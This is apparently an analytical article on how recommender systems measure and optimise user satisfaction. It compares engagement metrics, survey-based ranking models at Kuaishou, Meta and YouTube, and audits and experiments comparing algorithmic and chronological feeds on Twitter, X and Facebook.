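| Measure | Old formula | EMER without the division by time | Full EMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes, offline | 0.556 | 0.678 | 0.706 |
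| Likes per unit time, offline | 0.555 | 0.516 | 0.567 |
| Likes, live | – | −1.6% | +0.4% |
| Follows, offline | 0.561 | 0.680 | 0.704 |
| Follows per unit time, offline | 0.556 | 0.505 | 0.587 |
| Follows, live | – | −7.9% | +0.2% |

The version without the division by time scored far better than the old formula on the ordinary metric, but it would have reduced follows on Kuaishou by 8%. The metric per unit time correctly showed whether follows, comments and shares would rise or fall under both versions. The test was small, comparing only two versions of one system, and the team designed the metric after seeing the mismatch.

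In He and colleagues' work, dividing by time aligned an offline estimate of likes, follows, comments and shares with the live numbers for those actions. This is useful to an engineer who wants to avoid a failed launch. He and colleagues write that the division is vital for aligning offline training with users' real satisfaction, but even a metric that predicts likes perfectly can't show whether people were glad to have watched.

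### When no click is a good sign

Platforms can underrate things that people didn't click, as well as overrate things they clicked or watched. Someone who types "boiling point of ethanol" into a search engine may read the answer at the top of the page and leave. Researchers call this good abandonment. A system that counts clicks records it as a failure, and will record more such failures as the answers on the page improve.

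In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, a Microsoft study by Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), trained judges watched recordings of search sessions and decided whether each query had succeeded. They judged that 53.2% of the 1,895 queries without a click had succeeded, and that 6.5% of the 5,009 queries with a click had failed. The sample deliberately included extra sessions that were hard to interpret, so these aren't the rates for searches in general, but they show that a missing click is close to useless as a sign of failure.

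The researchers used these judgements to train a model that estimates success from behaviour. For a query without a click, the model combines several signals, because any one of them is ambiguous. Someone who stays on the page for a long time may be reading the answer or may be unable to find it. If they also scroll far down and then rephrase the query, they are probably struggling. The Session Success Rate is the average of these estimates across a session's queries.

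On queries without a click, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of successes and failures it classified correctly) was only 0.68. Guessing would give 0.5, and Microsoft's previous rule scored 0.45. The judges may also have been wrong, since they never asked the users, and in a recording a person who has given up can look much like one who has found the answer.

Good abandonment also happens in feeds. A cook may read a recipe in a caption and make the dish that evening without interacting with the post. A method such as BPR, which ranks items with a recorded interaction above those without one, would place the recipe below any video the cook had tapped on. Kuaishou and X partly avoid this by recording how long people look at a post, though a long look is ambiguous here too.

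Hwang and colleagues checked their measure, the Session Success Rate, against 12 past A/B tests, which they chose because the number of sessions per user had clearly gone up or down. The Session Success Rate moved significantly in the same direction as sessions per user in seven tests and in the opposite direction in one. It didn't move significantly in the other four. If the two measures were unrelated, their directions would match in at least seven out of eight tests only about 3.5% of the time, so they are probably related. Six of the seven matches came from tests of ranking and presentation. The five tests of other changes produced one match, one mismatch and three results with no significant movement.

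But sessions per user doesn't measure success either. The study counts a new session after 30 minutes without activity, so someone who gives up on a search and tries again an hour later adds a session because the first one failed. In the test where the two measures disagreed, the results don't show which one was wrong. Hwang and colleagues say the comparison doesn't prove that either measure captures satisfaction.

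### Checking satisfaction against engagement

Companies measure satisfaction because engagement may be misleading, but they often accept the measure because it agrees with engagement. Li and colleagues checked Kuaishou's questionnaire this way. They found that users had engaged less than they did on average with videos they reported being dissatisfied with, and more with those they reported being satisfied with, and concluded that the answers were reliable enough to train on.

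Some agreement between survey answers and behaviour is reassuring, because answers unrelated to what people did might well be random taps. But agreement on average can't show whether the survey is right in the cases where it disagrees with behaviour, and those cases are the reason for having a survey. Suppose people say they are dissatisfied with 100 videos, of which they left 70 early and watched 30 to the end. Engagement with the 100 videos is low on average, so the answers agree with behaviour overall. That would be true whether the 30 were videos that people couldn't stop watching and later regretted, or videos they marked by mistake.

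The problem gets worse if a team chooses between survey questions by how well they agree with engagement. Suppose satisfaction and engagement have a correlation of 0.6. One question has a correlation of 0.9 with satisfaction and is related to engagement only through satisfaction, so its correlation with engagement is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. Another question has the reverse pattern, with a correlation of 0.9 with engagement and 0.54 with satisfaction. A team that picks the question that best matches engagement will choose the second, which is the worse measure of satisfaction, and will then conclude that satisfaction and engagement have a correlation of 0.9 instead of 0.6.

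Platforms choose survey questions by how well the answers match their existing metrics, which aren't always measures of engagement. Participants from several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had tried different wordings until the answers matched their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the "good for the world" question because it correlated with its other measures of misinformation. The workshop report points out that a company could use this method to find an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial ranking change.

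Hardly any TikTok users answer enough surveys to test whether a model of survey answers can rank one person's videos correctly. Yu and colleagues therefore tested their model for the satisfaction survey on likes, shares and favourites. A model would score lower on this test for correctly predicting that someone would report being unhappy with a video they had pressed like on. The researchers also report that the share of favourable survey answers correlates strongly with TikTok's number of daily users, but this supports the survey only if daily use is a sign of satisfaction.

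Bakhshi and colleagues made the opposite argument. Answers to their survey question shared little information with likes, comments and other actions, and they took this as evidence that the survey adds something new. That is a better reason to run a survey than Kuaishou's, but random answers would share even less information with likes, so the team still had to show that the answers meant something. For this they relied mainly on whether users returned the next day.

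Better evidence has to come from outside the logs. Bakhshi and colleagues had eight people think aloud as they answered questions, which can reveal whether people understand a question as the researchers intend. A platform could also ask the same people about the same videos a day later to see which answers stay the same.

A platform could also test its satisfaction survey by making some videos worse on purpose. Suppose a random group of viewers gets a repair video that stops just before the last step. Their watch time will barely change, since they don't know the ending is missing. If their survey answers are no worse than other viewers', the survey isn't measuring whether the video was useful to them.

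## What audits and experiments on live feeds found

Outsiders can't check most of what platforms say about their users' satisfaction, so some researchers have recruited their own participants. They ask people about posts from their own feeds, or pay them to change a setting for a few weeks. They usually compare the platform's ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first.

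### Twitter users judge both timelines

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people tweets they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so that participants couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

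Each participant then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order. One question was whether they wanted to see tweets like this one when they used Twitter, and they could answer yes, no or indifferent. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
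| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |

People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. If a yes counts as 1, indifferent as 0 and a no as −1, and the three answers were equally common, one standard deviation would be about 0.8 points. The overall gain would then be like five answers in every 100 moving up one step, such as from indifferent to yes. The loss on political tweets would be like 15 in every 100 moving down one step.

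Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. So the ranked timeline as a whole did better on both engagement and stated preference, though the gain in stated preference was tiny. For political content, the two measures appear to have diverged.

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt worse about their opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). They also reported feeling happier, angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to increase happiness but reduce the other three emotions, because platforms test their rankings for retention.

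For political tweets, this looks like the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the proxy does harm. But the study compares only two feeds, so it can't show whether people would have preferred a ranking that put less weight on engagement. The ranked timeline also included tweets from strangers, and people may want political opinions from strangers less than from accounts they follow, whatever order the tweets appear in.

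The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collected the data, so they are unlikely to have picked out lucky results. But their sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. About 53% of participants were under 35, compared with 33% in a national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. Participants also had to judge every tweet, including ones they would normally have scrolled past.

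### Re-ranking the same tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see, with ties broken at random. Nobody used this timeline. The researchers had sorted it by stated preference, so it was bound to do well on that measure, and its results on other measures are more informative.

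The new timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents, and the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat, for example, would have seen fewer Republicans insulting Democrats but about as many Democrats insulting Republicans. The new timeline made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side.

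With only three possible answers, many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, hostile content fell a great deal and readers didn't see more from their own side. The result is promising, but the pool was very small. Twitter's engagement ranking had already chosen about half of the twenty tweets, so polite tweets from opponents, which readers might have welcomed, were often missing.

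### Moving people to a chronological feed

For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to move a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranking to a chronological feed. This let them study what happens when people use a different feed for a while, which asking about single tweets doesn't show.

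Guess and colleagues report that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there. The users also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil language on Facebook. The change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation after up to three months.

The extra untrustworthy content is evidence against the idea that removing the ranking automatically improves a feed. The fall in time spent is harder to interpret, because the chronological feed may have been less interesting or, in Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, less moreish.

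A later experiment on X tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and off. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023. About three-quarters were using the algorithmic feed and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the study. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Only the engagement and political effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant.

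| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, 82% of those who switched to the algorithmic one used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The algorithm raised engagement, but the researchers found no sign that it made people's lives better or worse. This lack of a detectable effect is weak evidence that the ranking was worthless to them, because general wellbeing depends on work, health and family, and seven weeks of somewhat better posts might not change it enough to detect.

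Removing the ranking also had different effects on what people saw in the two experiments. In the Meta study, people saw more politics without it. On X they saw slightly less, with political posts making up 47% of the chronological feed and 50% of the algorithmic one. X's algorithm also cut the share of posts from news organisations from 27% to 11% and raised the share from entertainment accounts from 42% to 52%. A result from X may therefore not hold for Instagram.

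### What X promotes and what its users value

For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, published in August 2026, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, including caring for others, tradition and following rules. These values come from Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which researchers have tested in many cultures.

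The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. A browser extension collected each person's "For You" feed and posts from the accounts they followed.
2. A language model labelled the values that each post expressed.
3. Among posts from followed accounts, the researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to gain prominence in "For You".
4. They compared the order of the values X promoted with the order in which each person ranked them.

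The result is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

| | All users | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| What X's ranking promoted | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a second study | – | −0.20 | +0.04 |

The values in posts from followed accounts correlated at +0.30 with people's own values, with no difference between the parties. People had chosen accounts that roughly matched their values, but the ranking favoured the posts from those accounts that were a worse match. It favoured posts about conformity, security and tradition over posts about caring and dependability. For Republicans, though, both correlations are so close to zero that the ranking seems to have had little to do with their values.

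These correlations don't measure satisfaction. A nurse who values caring above everything may still want to read about a hospital scandal, and a post about the scandal may express anger and a demand for rules. The analysis also leaves out posts from strangers, which X's users also see. Still, the analysis suggests that the algorithm isn't simply giving people more of what they chose when they decided whom to follow.

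Epstein and colleagues think replies may be the cause. The posts people liked and reposted fitted their values fairly well, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.41 for Democrats and 0.22 and 0.28 for Republicans. For replies, the correlations were −0.07 for Democrats and +0.06 for Republicans. If Democrats often reply to posts to argue with them, and X counts a predicted reply for much more than a predicted like, the ranking will show them more posts to argue with.

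The evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, of which only about 65 (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs to be tested in an experiment. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's account of the research, goes further than the data when it states that users engage more with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies, showed the opposite pattern.

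X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, partly supported the explanation. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he confirmed that X had once favoured replies and said that angry replies had led people to see more "ragebait". He also said that in July 2026 X multiplied the weight on predicted replies by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude, but he gave no data. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), published the month before that change, found that "For You" contained significantly more toxic, polarising and political posts than the chronological feed. Researchers could repeat that audit to check whether Bier is right.

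### Instagram's objection

A chronological feed looks fairly attractive in these studies, at least for politics, and Australia's government wants to make one easier to get. On 8 September 2026, it announced a plan called "My Feed, My Way", which would require social media platforms to let users opt out of content that an algorithm recommends (Reynoso, 2026, *Australia targets big tech with algorithm opt-out bill*). Fortune's *Australia vows to hold big tech companies to account on social media* (2026) puts the fines at $78.6 million.

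Two days later, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told Australian journalists that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction scores drop sharply. *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that such a feed "ends up getting overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers". According to *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026), Meta and other platforms have repeatedly said that users claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm, but that engagement always declines when they get one.

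The claim about engagement is credible, since Guess and colleagues also found that people spent substantially less time on Instagram, but "as much as 50%" is the largest fall, not the typical one. Constantin replies that the fall is not a reason to oppose the bill, because Australian legislators see time on the platform as part of the harm.

That reply doesn't address satisfaction. If Instagram's users are much less satisfied with a chronological feed, the ranking benefits them, whatever its effect on their screen time. But the only evidence for this is the company's own statement. To judge it, outsiders would need to know the survey questions, how far the scores fell and whether Instagram assigned people to the chronological feed at random.

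YouGov's polling seems to contradict Mosseri. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest social media users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian report from late August on YouGov's findings, adds that the preference for chronological order depends strongly on age, and suggests that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it.

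That is possible, but people who already like algorithmic feeds may use social media more, and a single poll can't show which explanation is right. Age could also explain the link if younger people use social media more and, for unrelated reasons, prefer algorithms. In Gauthier and colleagues' sample, by contrast, people who had chosen X's chronological feed used X slightly more often than those on the algorithmic one. They had to change a setting to get it, which frequent users may be more likely to do.

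### Why the results can all be true

A ranking can easily beat a chronological feed without being good. Suppose a woman follows a shop that posts ten times a day and her sister, who posts once a week. A chronological feed will contain 70 posts from the shop for every one from her sister, and she will miss her sister's post if she opens the app on the wrong day. Almost any ranking that favors the people she cares about will improve on that. Mosseri's complaint about brands may be right, but it shows only that Instagram's ranking is better than no selection.

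The algorithm also influences chronological feeds, because people who turn the ranking off still follow the accounts it led them to. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to X's algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. In the chronological feeds these people would have seen, posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common than in the feeds of people who had never switched. The accounts people follow may also keep posting in the style and at the rate that the ranking rewarded.

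A few experiments have tested engagement ranking more fairly, by comparing it with another kind of ranking. Northwestern (2026) describes one that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post a lot. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

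*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a similar test on X. Moving hostile partisan posts down the feed made people feel warmer towards the other party, and moving them up made people feel colder. Neither change had a statistically significant effect on the usual engagement metrics. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested alternative rankings on X, Facebook and Reddit, including one that removed the most political fifth of the posts, and also reports less polarisation without a loss of engagement. So feeds with similar engagement can affect people quite differently, and a company that compares them by engagement alone would have no reason to prefer the better one.

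Average satisfaction can also rise while one kind of content gets worse. Suppose a fifth of the tweets in both of Milli and colleagues' timelines were political. With an overall difference of +0.06 and a political difference of −0.18, the difference for all other tweets would be about +0.12. If Twitter had ranked only the other tweets and left the political ones in chronological order, the overall gain would have been about +0.10. A team that looked only at the average would see its ranking beat the chronological feed and might never look for the loss on political tweets. Instagram's ranking could likewise improve the average score and still show people political posts or diet videos they would rather not see.

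Surveys of current users also miss people who left because they disliked the feed. Suppose 1,000 people join an app with a ranked feed, 300 dislike it and leave, and 560 of the remaining 700 are satisfied. The app's survey will show 80% satisfaction, although only 56% of those who joined were satisfied. If the company then moves some of the 700 to a chronological feed, their satisfaction may well fall sharply, because the ranking suited them. The 300 who left might have preferred the chronological feed, but they are no longer there to ask. Academic studies have the same gap, since Gauthier and colleagues and Milli and colleagues both recruited only people who still used the platform regularly.

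People who leave during a test can bias the result the other way. If those who hate the chronological feed stop opening Instagram, the survey reaches only those who can put up with it, and satisfaction falls by more than the survey measures. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 22.7% of people who had to switch feeds, in either direction, dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who kept the same feed. This small difference may be due to chance, and further checks suggested it didn't explain the political results.

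YouGov's poll also counts each person equally, whereas a platform's metrics mostly reflect its heaviest users. Suppose the heaviest users are a fifth of the population and spend three hours a day on social media, while everyone else spends 20 minutes. Chronological feeds lead by 20 percentage points in the poll, but would lead by only about four if responses were weighted by hours of use. Surveys that pop up during use will mostly reach the heaviest users, who like the platform's algorithm best.

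Finally, the poll asked about kinds of feed, while Milli and colleagues asked about particular tweets. Someone who tells a pollster that they want a chronological feed may be picturing news from their friends, and might be disappointed by the brands and publishers that Mosseri describes. But they may also want things that ratings of single posts can't capture, such as knowing why a post is there, or being able to stop when they reach the last post they saw yesterday. So the same person could rate the algorithm's individual posts slightly higher and still prefer the chronological feed.

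## Ranking by survey answers and stated wishes

A platform can keep its ranking and still take the user's own judgement into account, by surveying users or letting them tell the feed what they want. Survey answers are hard to use directly because the platform has to rank videos the user hasn't seen yet, and on Kuaishou fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. Engineers therefore train a model to predict how each user would answer, and rank partly by its predictions.

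### Predicting answers that people never gave

Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe an early version of this at Google in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*. They extended the YouTube recommender described in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, which picks candidates from the whole catalogue for another model to sort. It is trained with REINFORCE, a method that makes a recommendation more probable the larger the reward that followed it. Until then, the reward had been engagement alone.

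The researchers first looked at more than two million items that users had rated from one to five. People tended to finish more of the items they rated highly, but at every rating the share they finished varied widely, so completion couldn't stand in for the survey. They then added a second output to the network, which predicts the chance that a user would give an item a 4 or a 5. The new reward is

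engagement · predicted chance, if the chance is above 0.75, and otherwise 0

Suppose engagement is minutes watched. One person watches a celebrity quiz for 10 minutes, with a predicted 0.6 chance of being satisfied, and a cello lesson for 4 minutes, with a 0.9 chance. Under the old reward, the quiz scores 10 and the lesson 4. Multiplying by the chance of satisfaction gives 6 and 3.6, so the quiz still scores higher. With the cut-off, the quiz gets no reward. In live tests, multiplication alone reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement, while the version with the cut-off did both.

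A later version of the paper, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (2025), reports a live test that ran for more than a month on a fixed group of users. Five-star answers rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Likes rose by 0.53%, dislikes fell by 1.11% and dismissals fell by 3.03%, although the survey model had used none of these actions.

The team's main measure is less convincing. Because survey answers are so rare, Christakopoulou and colleagues judged the test mostly by combining engagement with a second model's predictions of how people would have answered. By this measure, satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. The second model has a different design, but if both models learned from the same survey, they may be wrong about the same people. The researchers also found that predicting "satisfied or not" worked better than predicting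 the exact rating, and suggest this may be because the second model was trained with a similar loss. If so, part of the gain came from that similarity in training.

In offline tests, information about the user and the context predicted survey answers as accurately as information about the item did. Some people probably give high ratings more readily than others. With a cut-off of 0.75, the system could set almost every reward to zero for a user who seldom gives more than three stars, so it would learn least from the people who are hardest to please.

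### A survey layer on Facebook Reels

In January 2026, Meta described a simpler design for Facebook's short videos, in which a small extra model estimates the probability that a user would say a video matches their interests. The model takes the main ranking network's predictions of behaviour as input, along with some information about the video and the user's behaviour and interests. Meta trains it on survey answers, converted from a five-point scale to yes or no.

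Meta adds that probability to the value formula as another term. Videos with a high predicted match get a modest boost, and those with a low one move down. Meta also uses the model earlier in the process, to reorder each user's list of inferred interests and to train the candidate search to imitate its predictions. Otherwise, a video that matched someone's interests might never reach the final ranking.

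A few thousand survey answers a day are too few to train a large network from scratch, but enough to train a small model that takes good predictions of behaviour as input. But the small model then gets most of its information about each video from those predictions. Suppose a woman would probably watch either of two videos for 40 seconds, and is as likely to like, share or comment on one as the other. One shows a knitting stitch she has been trying to learn, and the other is about an actor's divorce. Unless the model's other inputs distinguish the two videos, it predicts the same survey answer for both.

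The model did much better on survey answers than Meta's earlier rules of thumb.

| | Rules of thumb | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

A video picked by the model is about 24 percentage points more likely to match than a random one, compared with nine points for a video picked by the rules. But more than a third of the model's picks aren't matches, according to the people who watched them.

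Meta then ran A/B tests with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%, and retention improved, though Meta doesn't say by how much. The engagement gain is surprisingly large compared with those at Kuaishou, where engineers consider 1% a success, but Meta's post doesn't define "total user engagement" or give the length of the tests.

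The rise in survey ratings is real evidence, because it comes from people's answers, not the model's predictions of them. However, the ranking now optimises for answers to the same question Meta uses to judge it. If people tap 5 for any video about their hobby, even a dull one, the new ranking will show more dull hobby videos and its ratings will go up. Asking some users a different question, such as whether a video was worth their time, would be a more independent check.

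### A separate path through Kuaishou's network

Kuaishou's engineers changed the ranking network itself. If a network trains on behaviour and survey answers together, the behaviour swamps the answers. Giving each answer thousands of times more weight isn't a safe remedy, because a few careless taps could then disturb the ranking for everyone. EASQ, the system that Li and colleagues built, gives survey answers their own part of the network. It works like this:

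1. EMER, the existing ranking network, turns information about a user and a video into a list of numbers, h.
2. A small add-on computes a correction, d, to that list.
3. The sum, h + d, goes into two further sets of small networks. One set produces y, the score by which the feed sorts videos, and the other produces s, a satisfaction score.
4. Pairs built from behaviour train the route to y, using the same loss as BPR. They can change how the network computes h, but not how it computes d.
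5. Pairs built from survey answers train the route to s. They can change how the network computes d, but not how it computes h.
6. A third loss uses the survey pairs to adjust y.

The add-on is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) module, which replaces a large table of adjustable numbers with the product of two thin ones. A 1,000 by 1,000 table has a million numbers to learn, while two 1,000 by 8 tables have 16,000 in total, so training them takes far fewer examples.

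For two videos i and j, where the survey answer was better for i, the loss in step 5 is

−log σ(s_i − s_j)

Such pairs may be hard to find. At Kuaishou's response rate, even someone who watches 100 videos a day takes more than half a year to give two answers, and those may well be the same. Pairing answers from different people would give many more examples, but the order within a pair would then partly reflect which person is easier to please.

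The loss in step 6 has the form of DPO:

−log σ( β · log[y₊/s₊] − β · log[y₋/s₋] )

Here + marks the video with the better answer and − marks the other. The score y replaces the model in training, and the satisfaction score s replaces the reference model. Li and colleagues wanted a reference that could adapt to users' changing tastes, which DPO's usual frozen copy can't do. The satisfaction score changes with every new batch of answers, but it can't keep the ranking close to its earlier behaviour because it isn't a copy of the ranking model.

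Suppose a repair video got a better survey answer than a prank, but their main scores are 0.4 and 0.6. With Kuaishou's β of 0.1, the loss is 0.75 if their satisfaction scores are 0.8 and 0.4, and 0.71 if their satisfaction scores are equal. In both cases, training raises the repair video's main score relative to the prank's, and the push is only about 3% stronger in the first case. With scores like these, the push depends almost entirely on which video got the better survey answer, and the choice of reference makes little difference.

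In offline tests on survey answers, Li and colleagues compared EASQ with simpler methods rebuilt on top of EMER. In one of their two settings, NDCG@5 was 0.335 when they simply added survey answers to EMER's training, 0.348 with an extra output like the one in Google's system, and 0.373 with EASQ. Removing the LoRA add-on worsened EASQ's results the most, and removing the DPO term also worsened them.

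They then tested EASQ live for seven days on 5.1% of the main traffic. The table shows the changes relative to Kuaishou's existing system.

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| Dissatisfied answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Rate of answering | +1.601% | +1.692% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos viewed | +0.634% | +0.840% |
| Shares | +2.177% | +2.052% |
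| Seven-day lifetime | +0.042% | +0.043% |

These changes are small but in the right direction. If 70% of answers were favourable before, a 0.929% rise brings that to 70.65%, or less than one extra favourable answer per 100.

Even that is uncertain, because the third row shows that the new ranking also changed how many people answered. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers were favourable before EASQ. If EASQ made nobody more satisfied but 16 more people answered, all favourably, the favourable share would rise to 70.5%. That increase would be about 70% of the reported gain. The new answers were probably not all favourable, but people may well be more willing to answer a survey about a video they enjoyed. Weighting answers by each person's chance of responding, as TikTok does, would help separate changes in satisfaction from changes in who answers.

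The comparison also changes two things at once, since EASQ adds both survey answers and new networks to EMER. Larger networks often predict better regardless of what they are trained on. A fairer comparison would add the same networks to EMER and train them on likes.

### Giving more weight to conflicting pairs

Shao and colleagues, also at Kuaishou, tried to bring the ranking closer to satisfaction without any additional survey answers. Their system, UAME, was published in July 2026 and works on top of either EMER or EASQ. For each video, it produces a score m and a variance v, which represents how uncertain the score is. The estimated probability that video i belongs above video j is

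Φ( (m_i − m_j) / √(v_i + v_j) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the scores differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is 0.84. If both variances are 2, it drops to 0.69.

The training labels come from eight predicted behaviours, including clicks, watch time and likes. When these rank two videos differently, no order matches them all, and the model reduces its loss by raising the variances. Because it could do this for every video without learning any order, the researchers added a penalty for large variances. They also train the variances directly, by measuring how much each video's position changes across the eight rankings and pushing the model to give higher variances to videos whose positions change more.

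UAME then weights each pair by its total variance, U = v_i + v_j:

weight = 2 · (U − smallest U) / (largest U − smallest U)

The most uncertain pair in a batch of training data counts double, and the least uncertain pair doesn't count at all.

On EASQ's survey data, adding UAME raised NDCG@5 from 0.375 to 0.408. A video with a good answer came first in 53.1% of tests, up from 48.5%, and at least one was in the top five in 90.6%, up from 81.9%. These would be large improvements, but the test may have been small. UAME's 53.1% is 17/32 and its 90.6% is 29/32, and several results for the simpler methods in Li and colleagues' paper are also multiples of 1/32, which would be a strange coincidence in a test with thousands of users. The figures may be averages or medians over small batches, but if the test covered only 32 users, the rise from 81.9% to 90.6% would amount to about three people.

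In a seven-day live test, UAME increased watch time by 0.03% and likes by 0.94% compared with EMER. Compared with EASQ, it increased watch time by 0.22% and likes by 1.35%. The live results cover only engagement and retention, not survey answers.

UAME assumes that when a user's behaviours conflict over a pair, the pair's label is likely to be furthest from the user's true preference. To test this, Shao and colleagues used survey answers as a stand-in for true satisfaction and measured how far the average order from behaviour departed from the survey order. Over three million samples, this error correlated with the model's uncertainty at 0.65.

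Conflict between behaviours is almost guaranteed to correlate positively with label error, as long as behaviours that agree are usually right. The error is always 1/2 when behaviours split evenly. When they all agree, it is 0 if they are right and 1 if they are wrong, so if they are right nine times out of ten, the average error is only 0.1. Pairs with conflict therefore have a larger average error, but the largest errors are all on pairs without conflict. For example, a video of a street fight would rank above a good recipe on every behaviour if people watched it to the end, commented on it and shared it, even if they then wished they hadn't seen it.

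UAME gives such pairs little weight, which at least limits how much the model learns from them. It is less clear why giving *more* weight to conflicting pairs should help. Labels split four to four pull the model towards a tie, and doubling their weight pulls it there harder without adding information about which video the person preferred. Statisticians would normally give less weight to less reliable evidence. The method may instead work because ignoring the easy pairs lets the network concentrate on close calls, such as splits of five to three, where the majority gives some indication of what the person preferred. When UAME is used on top of EASQ, survey answers may also have more influence on pairs where the behaviours cancel out.

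Kuaishou could test the idea more directly by grouping the pairs that have survey answers by how many behaviours agree, then counting how often the majority matches the survey. If unanimous behaviours are nearly always right, conflict is a good marker of bias. If they are wrong a quarter of the time, using conflict to find errors, as UAME does, would miss most of them.

### Telling the feed what to show

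Users can also tell a platform directly what they want. Facebook added buttons for this in 2022 (Meta, *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed*, 2022). They were first called "Show more" and "Show less", and are now "Interested" and "Not interested". As with surveys, the response rate is low because few people press them. Meta (2022) explained that its engineers still had to train a model to predict people's preferences from this smaller number of data points.

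*Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes controls that Facebook added on 13 October 2026. Users can type what they want into a chatbot in ordinary language. They can also see a list of the interests that Facebook has inferred from their behaviour, and add or remove topics. Pressing one of the two buttons may bring up a follow-up question about what they liked or disliked. The controls cover the main feed and Reels, and Facebook says they take effect immediately.

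A user's instruction can contain information that a platform could not learn from any amount of viewing. In an example from Trattner, a user who writes "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos" separates a source from a subject, although they may have watched both equally. Users can also correct a mistake directly by removing a wrongly inferred interest, whereas a low survey rating for one video leaves the platform to work out what was wrong with it.

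But Meta combines users' instructions with its existing signals, as Trattner points out, so later behaviour may outweigh the instructions. Suppose a man asks for fewer true-crime videos, and the feed responds by subtracting 0.3 from their scores. A typical one used to score 0.8 from predicted engagement and now scores 0.5, below the cookery videos at 0.6. Then he watches two true-crime videos that a friend sent him. Predicted engagement for the topic rises to 1.0, so true-crime videos score 0.7 after the subtraction and return to the top of his feed. The platform is still applying his request, but he will probably think it has ignored him.

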